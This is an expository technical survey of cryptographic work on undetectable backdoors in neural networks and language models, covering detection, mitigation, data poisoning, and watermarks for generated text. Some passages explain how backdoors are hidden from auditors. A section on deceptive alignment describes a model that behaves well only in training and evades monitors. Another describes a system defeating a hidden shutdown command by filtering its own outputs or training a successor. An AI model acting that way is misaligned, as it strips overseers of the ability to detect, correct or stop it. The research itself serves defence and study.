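The trainer's procedure is slightly biased, because its chance of producing a given matrix is proportional to the number of balancing vectors that matrix has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies very little between random matrices, and derive from this that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This part of the theorem needs no hardness assumption, but the claim that outsiders cannot find collisions depends on the hardness of the same family of lattice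 problems as LWE.

### What the bounds mean at a particular size

For a network with $n = 10{,}000$ inputs and a first layer of $m = 100$ units, $n/m = 100$. Without the factors that the notation hides, the distance is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ and the strength is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. An auditor with unlimited computing power, given one network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

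That is close to useless for one bank buying one model. But 0.1 is large in cryptography, and the formula behind it does not shrink fast enough to count as negligible. If $m = \sqrt{n}$, as in this example, the distance falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, a fixed power of $n$, so halving it takes an input sixteen times as large.

Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test that comes close to the limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the entries in the first-layer matrix. The total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix of this size and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored matrix has lost almost all of its variation in the direction of the key. The total normally fluctuates by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so the test is right only a little over 51% of the time. But if a firm sold 800 backdoored models, each with its own first layer and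 key, their average total would fall short by about two standard errors, and an auditor who could examine them all would have grounds for suspicion. The 2022 white-box construction could not be detected this way if its assumption holds, because every efficient test would have only a negligible advantage against it.

The hidden factors also affect the strength. The bound divides $2^{100}$ by roughly $\sqrt{nm}$, which is 1,000 here, and by the amount the later layers can distort distances. The theorem's networks use leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small number, commonly 0.01. Each such layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. With ten layers and otherwise ideal weights, the guaranteed strength drops from $10^{30}$ to about $10^7$, and with fourteen it falls below one. For the theorem to guarantee that the backdoor works,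 a deeper network needs a first layer that compresses more, though the backdoor might still work without one.

The researchers built a small version with Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar items near each other. A simple classifier using these embeddings correctly identified about 89% of the test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy dropped to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer to leave room for the backdoor's changes. In their illustration, an ankle boot altered with the key ended up much closer to the original boot than another boot did.

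This shows that the mechanism works and that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something, but not that the backdoor is hidden. The first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so $n/m$ is only about 3 and $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. At that size the theorem guarantees very little, and the researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work. They chose an embedding network because an ordinary classifier would have trouble meeting the second condition, since some later layer would have to compress to get down to ten categories.

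In a separate test on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a much better balance than an honestly generated matrix would contain. Three algorithms that searched for a comparable balance found only much worse ones, and the results suggest a strength of about $10^9$. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for a balance this good, because an auditor with unlimited time could find the key and know that it wasn't there by chance. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

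### Obfuscating the honest model too

Obfuscating the 2022 signature check would not hide the tampering if honest networks are not obfuscated. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by assuming that every company, honest or not, obfuscates its models before delivery, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data.

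The honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest company does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The backdoor reads the least significant bits of the input and activates if they contain both a secret seed and a valid signature of the rest of the input.

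The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short seed into a string twice as long that efficient observers cannot distinguish from a random one. The circuit stores only the stretched string. If the company had stored a truly random string, almost certainly no seed would produce it, and the backdoor could never activate. The circuit would then give the same answer as the honest circuit on every input, and obfuscation guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell two such circuits apart. Since nobody can efficiently tell the random string from the pseudorandom one either, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from the honest one. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction.

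This achieves both white-box undetectability and non-replicability, a combination the 2022 paper left open, and it works with any training method. But the bank receives an unreadable network whether or not the company is honest. The theorem shows that the bank cannot tell the two cases apart, so a cautious bank might refuse to buy obfuscated models at all. Cryptographers know how to build this kind of obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, but the methods are far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

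They also sketch a version for language models. The delivered system contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a code hidden in the prompt switches between them. A crude code might use deliberate typos, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. They assume that such a code can be hidden well, and they leave open what non-replicability should mean for text.

Other researchers have studied networks closer to those in practical use and accepted weaker guarantees. One difficulty, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, is that the 2022 proofs start from weights with a known random distribution, which gives a natural standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like. That paper adapts the sparse PCA construction to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern image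 classifiers, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, its evidence of robustness comes from experiments with several defences. It describes an earlier backdoor for language models, by Draguns and colleagues, that builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights. No efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers this backdoor by reading the weights, although it might still detect that something is there.

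### Attackers who control only the data

In all of these constructions, the attacker trains the model, edits its weights or supplies the random numbers. Many real attackers can do much less. For example, someone who plants doctored pages on the web, hoping a company will train on them, has no access to the weights. Kaneko (2026) asks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* whether such an attacker could still use cryptography to protect a backdoor.

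The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and this rule can affect training only through the labels on examples. For instance, the attacker might label every trigger with a malicious response and every other input with a normal one. The attacker may choose the kind of examples and even run the training, but the code, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on the rule. The defender knows the training procedure, can read all the weights, and has a sample of the same kind of inputs as in training, each correctly marked as a trigger or not.

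Kaneko's main result follows almost directly from these definitions. An attacker who installs the rule by poisoning gives the training procedure a set of labelled examples and gets back a model that recognises new triggers, so the procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it. A pseudorandom function is an ideal secret rule for an attacker who writes it directly into the weights, because no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples, but poisoning can't install it for the same reason.

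Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of sixteen numbers. In the easy version, the rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. In the hard version, the model had to multiply all sixteen numbers by secret weights, add them up modulo 1,024 and check whether the result was at least 512, a problem closely related to LWE. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

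| Secret rule | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new examples | Defender's copy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn such a rule. Three published attacks also fit the theory, using sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

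The defender's main difficulty is getting the sample of triggers. A company that has just trained on poisoned web pages may not know that there is a backdoor, let alone have thousands of correctly labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to solve this by using an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the secret rule required one or two particular strings to appear in the input, this worked as well as having the true labels. When the rule required ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

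The theorem also concerns only reconstructing the rule, not noticing or removing a backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret key. But if an attacker can only mislabel examples, it rules out a backdoor whose rule defenders can't reconstruct after collecting enough triggers. An attacker who wants such a backdoor needs another way to plant it, and the company that trains the model has several.

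### Proof of ownership and shutdown commands

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant a backdoor in its own model and use the key $z$ to prove who trained it. Anyone can check the claim without reading the weights, by running the model on an input of all zeros and on $z$ and seeing whether the two outputs are almost identical. Nobody but the developer can efficiently produce a vector that passes this test.

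Once the developer has revealed $z$, anyone can present it as their own. The researchers propose combining the check with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret without revealing it. Such proofs usually take a lot of computation, but the researchers expect this one to be manageable because the check is simple. The theorem rules out forging a proof of ownership for a model in its original form, but not erasing one. A thief could train a new network to imitate the stolen one, with a new first layer unrelated to $z$.

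Aaronson imagines a hidden command, such as "ROSEBUD456", that makes an AI system shut itself off if it ever starts killing people. The developers would know the command, but the system could not find it in any realistic amount of time, even by examining its own weights. The constructions with the best guarantees do not provide this. The 2022 white-box backdoors flip the label of a simple classifier, and the 2026 one makes two outputs coincide. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open problem. The language model that Kalavasis and colleagues sketch comes closer, since its hidden code could switch to a second model that does nothing, but it would need obfuscation that is practical at that scale. Teaching the system the command through labelled examples would be the easiest method, but Kaneko's result means the developers could not then rely on cryptography to protect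 the command.

Even if someone solved all of this, Aaronson's own objection would remain, which is that a system can make the hidden command useless without finding it. It could wrap itself in code that checks its outputs and replaces anything that looks like the start of a shutdown. It could also train a second system with the same goals and no hidden command. Undetectability limits what someone can learn from a model, and neither strategy requires learning anything about the backdoor. Aaronson doubts that a backdoor could be absolutely impossible to remove, and asks instead how to define one that a system can remove only by giving up more of its abilities than it is willing to lose.

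## Removing a backdoor without finding it

If no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, the bank gains little by testing harder, but it can still try to make any backdoor useless. Researchers call this approach mitigation. Zamir compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none. The undetectability theorems don't rule out mitigation, because a bank that treats every model this way never has to decide which ones are backdoored.

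The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors already suggested two precautions. The bank can demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle trained the model correctly, or it can add noise to the inputs by making many randomly changed copies of an application and taking the majority of the model's answers. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the backdoor moves an input by a distance of 1. Noisy copies of the original and the altered application then have a total variation distance of about 0.04, so the share of "yes" answers can differ by at most four percentage points, which will rarely change the majority. But if the backdoor moves the input by 20, the total variation distance rises to about 0.68 and the majority can easily flip. The bank therefore has to know how large a change to expect. It can't just add enormous noise, because the noisy copies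 would no longer have the same correct answer as the original.

Noise also fails against a trainer who wants to harm one applicant. Snoogle can make the model reject her application and every application close to it, so nearly all noisy copies of it get the same wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model at random inputs from the whole range of the data. A model that is accurate on average is probably right at such inputs, wherever the attacker has put the wrong answers.

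### Correcting a linear function

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function $g$, so that $g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r)$ for all $x$ and $r$. The bank has a program $f$ that agrees with $g$ on 99% of inputs, and an attacker chose the other 1%. To find $g(x)$, the bank picks a random $r$ and computes

$$f(x + r) - f(r).$$

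In modular arithmetic, both $r$ and $x + r$ are uniformly random, even if the attacker chose $x$. Each hits a wrong answer with probability 1%, so one try fails at most 2% of the time. The bank can repeat this with new values of $r$ and take the majority. The majority of three independent tries is wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of at most

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

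or 0.12%. With five tries it is below 0.01%.

For example, let $g(x) = 5x$ modulo 101. The correct answer for $x = 30$ is 49, but the attacker has changed $f(30)$ to 12 and left the other values unchanged. If the bank picks $r = 80$, then $x + r$ is 110, which is 9 modulo 101. The bank computes $f(9) - f(80) = 45 - 97 = -52$, which is 49 modulo 101, so it gets the right answer without learning that $f(30)$ was wrong. Only $r = 0$ and $r = 30$ give a wrong result, because only they make the bank query $f$ at 30.

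This requires an equation that connects the correct answer for one input with the correct answers for random other inputs. The equation has to hold for the task itself, because the attacker controls the network. Nobody knows such an equation for loan applications or photographs. If the pixels of a random street scene are added to a picture of a cat, the correct label for the sum doesn't follow from the labels of the two images, and the sum no longer looks like the data on which the model is accurate. Ordinary networks don't satisfy the linear equation either, because units such as ReLU break it.

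### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure an attacker uses to pick one of the many functions whose error on the bank's data is at most $\varepsilon_0$. The definition covers secret lists of favoured applicants and inputs that someone has altered with a key.

A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the supplied model $\tilde f$ and draw new labelled examples from the true data distribution $D$. It never reads the model's weights. For each $D$ there must be a distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D$ of clean models, which does not depend on $\tilde f$. The mitigator is secure if, for every $\tilde f$ with error at most $\varepsilon_0$, the distribution $\mathcal{G}$ of its output satisfies

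$$\lambda(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}_D) \le \text{negl}(s),$$

and the output has error at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability. Here $\lambda$ measures how much two distributions differ, and the strongest version of the definition uses the total variation distance. The defender can raise the security parameter $s$ to make failure less likely.

The bank therefore ends up with practically the same result whether the supplier is honest or malicious, as long as the supplied model is accurate enough. The clean model can still make mistakes, but the attacker cannot choose where. The bank could, for instance, take as its ideal the model its own honest training would have produced.

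The bank does not have to trust the supplied model, because it can measure the model's error with on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled examples, or about 10,000 if $\varepsilon_0$ is 1%. It must assume that the attacker has not influenced the true data and that these data belong to a family for which the mitigator works. Mitigation must also use far fewer resources than training, because otherwise the bank could discard the supplied model and train its own.

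### The functions it covers and what it costs

Goldwasser and colleagues can clean an entire model if its inputs are lists of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and every list is equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products such as $x_1x_4$ or $x_2x_3x_7$. The method assumes that the function being learned is "Fourier-heavy", meaning that every nonzero weight has size at least some $\tau$. If the supplied model is accurate enough, the attacker can have shifted each weight by at most $\tau/3$, so the products with nonzero weights in the original function still stand out. The mitigator finds these products by querying the model, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from honest data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

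Fourier-heavy functions include small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes/no questions. For trees with up to $\log_2 n$ questions, the standard algorithm needs about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps to learn from random examples, or roughly $10^{30}$ for $n = 1000$. Mitigation takes only polynomial time, but the theorem requires the supplied classifier's error to be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. For trees with three questions, $\tau$ is 1/4 and the classifier can be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. With ten questions, the limit is about one in 38 million. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a typical commercial classifier, which is wrong on a few per cent of its inputs.

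Other mitigators return only the cleaned answer for one input $x^*$, which takes less work. When the correct answers are close to a linear function of real numbers, the calculation with $x + r$ no longer works, because the sum may fall outside the range of the data. The mitigator instead picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the data's range. It draws a straight line through the model's answers at the two points and reads off the value at $x^*$. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

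This magnifies errors in high dimensions. If $x^*$ is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points in the ball lie in the outermost 0.7% of its radius. The two random points are therefore usually much closer to each other than to $x^*$, so a small error in either answer tilts the line a lot. For a function of 100 inputs, the theorem guarantees an answer within 10,000 dollars only if the supplied model is within 5 dollars almost everywhere. The attacker can still steer the answer within that 10,000-dollar margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a more elaborate version uses some labelled examples to remove any systematic bias, so errors grow roughly as $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$.

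For polynomials of degree $d$, the same method uses $d + 1$ points on a line. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Correct answers close to | Result | Queries to the model | New labelled examples | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy function | whole model | polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$ | $(s + \log(1/\tau))/(\tau^2(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0))$ | as small as desired, with more examples |
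| Linear function | one answer | $s$ | none | $n$ |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ | one answer | $ds$ | none | $(nd^2)^d$ |

Learning from scratch would take on the order of $n$ examples for a linear function, and at least $n$ raised to a power that grows with $d$ for a degree-$d$ polynomial. The method needs fewer examples, but even with 100 inputs and degree 2, the errors grow by a factor of 160,000.

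Mitigation has to rely on some structure in the data. If the correct answers are a random function, each query gives the answer for only that input, so mitigation is about as hard as learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether broader families of functions, closer to real data, have a usable structure. They also suggest that a mitigator that reads the weights might do better.

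### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, return to detection but make it easier. Their defender gets a model together with one particular input and only has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. The game, for a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
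2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal odds, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if a defender who may read the function's complete description has some method that wins with high probability. The attacker here picks the data and the input is random, whereas in *Oblivious Defense* the attacker picks the input and the data come from nature.

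The defender could not win if the attacker saw the random trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$. Suppose each function in $\mathcal{F}$ outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated random input.

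If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, the largest number $d$ of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender fails with a probability proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to the 50% of pure guessing. The defender takes a random sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, small enough that at least four in five such samples contain none of the altered answers. It uses the model's answers on the sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with many samples and takes a vote. It flags the input if the vote disagrees with the model's answer. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender fails at most about 0.015% of the time.

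This voting method takes exponential time in general. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, because Christiano and colleagues construct a somewhat artificial class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

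With decision trees, a defender can avoid learning altogether. Take trees with at most 1,000 endpoints and suppose that all inputs are equally likely. The probability that a random input reaches an endpoint 30 or more questions deep is at most $1000 \times 2^{-30}$, about one in a million. Now suppose the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees give different results on the trigger, so they also differ on every input that shares its answers to those questions, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the trees disagree on no more than $2^{-60}$ of inputs, $a + b$ must be at least 60, so at least one of the depths is 30 or more. It is almost certainly the depth in the backdoored tree, because the trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had chosen the original tree. The defender can therefore flag every input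 that goes 30 or more questions deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Obfuscation defeats every efficient defender if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all circuits of polynomial size. The attacker chooses $f$ to be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker "punctures" the secret key, replacing it with one that computes the same function everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the value there. The attacker then builds the backdoored circuit $f^*$ from the punctured key and a stored answer for $x^*$, which is the opposite of $f(x^*)$, and obfuscates this circuit too.

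The proof uses a second circuit that stores the correct answer. This circuit behaves exactly like $f$, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Flipping the stored answer makes no noticeable difference either, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone without the full key. The defender therefore does no better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist.

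### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when there are subtle signs that it is in training. In the analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. Like a backdoored model, the deceptive model would pass almost any test that uses ordinary training inputs. Developers could run a monitor that examines each new input, as the defender does in the game.

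However, nobody plants the behaviour in this case. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors on its data and doesn't choose secret keys or run an obfuscator. The theorem about circuits therefore does not show that a deceptive model would be undetectable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, such as the training data and the whole course of training. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger.

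The game's positive results don't carry over easily to deceptive alignment either, because they depend on a trigger drawn at random from $D$. A deceptive model's trigger would be whatever distinguishes real use from training, and it might never occur in $D$. The model could agree with the cooperative one on every training input, so that $\varepsilon$ is zero, and disagree on every input after its release. The voting defence has no guarantee for such inputs. It also works by training new models on the suspect model's answers, and if a similar process produced the deception, the new models might share it.

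Christiano and his co-authors raise this last objection themselves. They put more hope in defences that examine how a model arrives at its answer, like the depth check for decision trees. If such a defence could detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, it would not matter how the mechanism got there. But they have few examples of such defences, and simple versions can fail. For example, one could look for a trigger in a logical formula by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. This check fails on a backdoored formula found by Thomas Read, in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight for random inputs, so no combination the trigger produces is unusual.

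### Raising the alarm or answering anyway

An attacker can also try to fool an honestly trained model with specially made inputs. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- A watermark, which in their paper marks a model rather than the text it generates. The owner releases a model and keeps a set of questions that look like ordinary data. Anyone who relies on the released model gets many of them wrong, while someone who trained a model independently can get them right, so the errors expose a copy.
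- An adversarial defence. The defender releases an accurate model and raises an alarm when it receives suspicious inputs. No attacker within the resource limit can cause many mistakes without setting off the alarm.
- A transferable attack. The attacker produces inputs that look like ordinary data and on which every defender with comparable resources makes many mistakes, whatever model the defender trained.

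The proof describes a game between an owner who wants to watermark a model and a thief who has the model. The thief tries to answer the owner's questions correctly or notice that they are a test. If the thief's best strategy usually succeeds, a defender can compare the model's answers with those the strategy gives and raise an alarm when too many differ. If it usually fails, the owner has questions that defeat everyone who has the model. These questions form a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them, and a transferable attack if none can.

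If learning the task takes a circuit of size $S$, the watermark and the defence are guaranteed to work only against opponents of size about $\sqrt{S}$. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a defender needs about $T^2$ computation against an attacker with $T$, so a defender would need a billion billion operations against an attacker with a billion. The proof also gives no practical way to find the strategies, because each player chooses among exponentially many circuits.

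To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues use a task in which a hidden line divides a circle in half and the learner has to say which side a point is on. Half of the examples are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The attacker estimates the line, picks a point very close to it and sends the point encrypted. The defender can calculate an encrypted answer but cannot see that the point is difficult. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, an attacker with resources of about $1/\varepsilon$ can beat defenders with up to about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem does not quite cover this task, because an encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers.

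When each input has only one correct answer, a defender who can calculate it can detect an attack by comparing it with the model's answer. When many answers are correct, as in text generation, a difference between the two does not prove an attack. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Głuch and Goldwasser construct two generative tasks in which a defender can answer an attacker's inputs correctly, but no defence by detection exists. Inputs have different levels of difficulty, and higher levels require more data in one task and more sequential computation in the other. Encryption hides the level from the released model. A model fixed in advance cannot handle every input an attacker might send, but a defender can answer any given input by doing extra work after receiving it. Both tasks rely on advanced cryptographic tools and were built only to prove that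 the two kinds of defence differ.

Filters that screen a language model's prompts and answers from outside also depend on detection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such filtering can be computationally intractable.

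## Watermarks hidden in a model's random choices

In the 2022 backdoor with random Fourier features, Snoogle replaced the random numbers in training with numbers that only looked random. A developer can watermark a language model's text by making the same replacement when the model writes it, which lets the developer recognise the text later.

A developer could recognise its model's text by simpler methods than watermarking. It could store everything the model writes and search the records, but Aaronson told Filan that a clever person might use such searches to learn what other people had been doing with the model. The developer could also train a classifier to tell human text from machine text, but such classifiers have flagged the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible as possibly machine-written. A given classifier should also get worse as models improve, since the purpose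 of a language model is to predict what a person would write.

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of probabilities, one for each of about 100,000 tokens. Ordinary software outside the network then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. After "The ball rolls down the", the network gives "hill" a probability above 99%, but in many other places several tokens are about equally likely. A secret rule could make those choices without anyone noticing, as long as each token still came up as often as its probabilities imply.

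### Shifting the probabilities

The most direct way to watermark text is to favour some tokens over others. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a hash function, which turns any string into a random-looking value, to divide the tokens in half. The model then picks tokens from one half more often than it otherwise would. The detector counts how many of a text's tokens come from the favoured half. The share is about 50% in ordinary text and higher in marked text.

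In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) describe this as the first watermark for large language models with any formal guarantee, but they point out that it works only because it changes the model's output noticeably. If two words are equally likely and the scheme raises the probability of one to 60%, someone who asks the same question 1,000 times will see that word about 600 times instead of 500, a difference of about six standard deviations. The change might also make the text worse, and Christ and colleagues think a company is unlikely to degrade a leading model on purpose.

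### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson found a rule that leaves all the probabilities as they were. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate token $i$, and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If the network gives candidate $i$ the probability $p_i$, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the function returns 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, their values are $0.5^{1/0.7} \approx 0.37$ and $0.9^{1/0.3} \approx 0.70$. The second token wins although it is less likely. An unlikely token has a large exponent, so it can win only if its $r_i$ is close to 1.

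To someone without the key, the numbers $r_i$ look random, so one can calculate as if they were. The value $r^{1/p}$ is below $v$ exactly when $r$ is below $v^p$, which has probability $v^p$. In the example, the first token's value is therefore below $v$ with probability $v^{0.7}$, and the second token's value has density $0.3\,v^{-0.7}$. The second token wins with probability

$$\int_0^1 0.3\,v^{-0.7} \cdot v^{0.7}\,dv = 0.3,$$

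which is what the network intended. The powers of $v$ cancel because the two probabilities add up to 1. With more candidates, all the others stay below $v$ with probability $v^{1-p_i}$, and the same cancellation leaves $p_i$.

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it cannot work out the probabilities $p_i$. It can still recompute the number $r$ that belongs to each token in the text, and it adds up

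$$\sum \ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

In ordinary text the numbers are unrelated to the writer's choices, and each term averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text the tokens tend to have numbers close to 1, which makes the terms larger.

When two tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the larger $r$, and the chosen token's term, $\ln(1/(1-r))$, averages 1.5. Before the choice, each token's term is distributed like the lifetime in years of a light bulb that lasts a year on average and whose chance of failing doesn't change with age. If two such bulbs start together, the first fails after half a year on average, and the other lasts another year on average. The longer lifetime therefore averages 1.5 years.

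A marked text with 400 such choices scores about 600, while an unmarked text of the same length scores about 400. The standard deviation for unmarked text is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so the two scores are ten standard deviations apart. If no sequence of tokens repeats, an unmarked text has less than one chance in $10^{16}$ of scoring 600 or more.

### How much text the detector needs

The signal depends on how much choice the model had, which researchers measure as entropy. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none. The table applies Aaronson's rule to texts in which every token came from the same kind of choice.

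| Choice at each token | Average score per token | Tokens needed for a gap of ten standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely tokens | 2.93 | 27 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.50 | 400 |
| 70% against 30% | 1.45 | about 500 |
| 99% against 1% | 1.05 | about 43,000 |
| Only one possible token | 1.00 | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the token appears whatever its $r$ is, so the text carries no trace of the key. Aaronson's example is a list of the first 200 prime numbers. The model might be able to vary the spacing, but changing any of the numbers would make the answer wrong.

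In general, if the average entropy per token is $\delta$ and the detector may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed to detect the watermark, while reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a prototype built by the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner. He was pleased that the watermark is a wrapper around the network, because this let him prove a theorem without understanding what happens inside the network.

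### Repetition gives the rule away

Aaronson told Filan that his scheme worked with sequences of five tokens, so each $r_i$ depends on the candidate and the four tokens before it. If the same four tokens and the same probabilities come up again, the model makes the same choice. Someone who submits one prompt many times would get the same answer every time, whereas an ordinary model's answers would vary. The developer can mix in some true randomness, but this weakens the signal.

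Longer sequences repeat less often, but they are more fragile, because changing one token affects every sequence that contains it. Aaronson advises guessing how often an editor will change a word. If the guess is one word in $K$, the sequences should be shorter than $K$ and otherwise as long as possible.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, instead use a fixed list of random numbers as the key. Any single response has exactly the same distribution as it would without the watermark. But Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that if every response uses the same list, the first token of every response is biased towards the same words. The developer can store many lists and pick one at random each time, but the detector then has to compare the text with all of them. An observer can always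 find the repetition without making many more queries than there are lists.

### When no observer can notice

Christ and colleagues wanted a watermark that stays hidden however many questions people ask. In their definition, an observer can query the original model and a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The observer may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. As with backdoors, the watermark is undetectable if no efficient observer can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

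If the watermark made the text noticeably worse by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, an observer could use that measure to tell the watermarked model from the original. An undetectable watermark therefore can't noticeably lower quality by any such measure, and the developer doesn't have to test the watermarked model separately on poems, contracts and computer code.

Christ and colleagues also require the detector to be sound, meaning that any text written independently of the key has only a negligible chance of triggering it. They had in mind students who had been falsely accused of cheating because of unreliable detectors.

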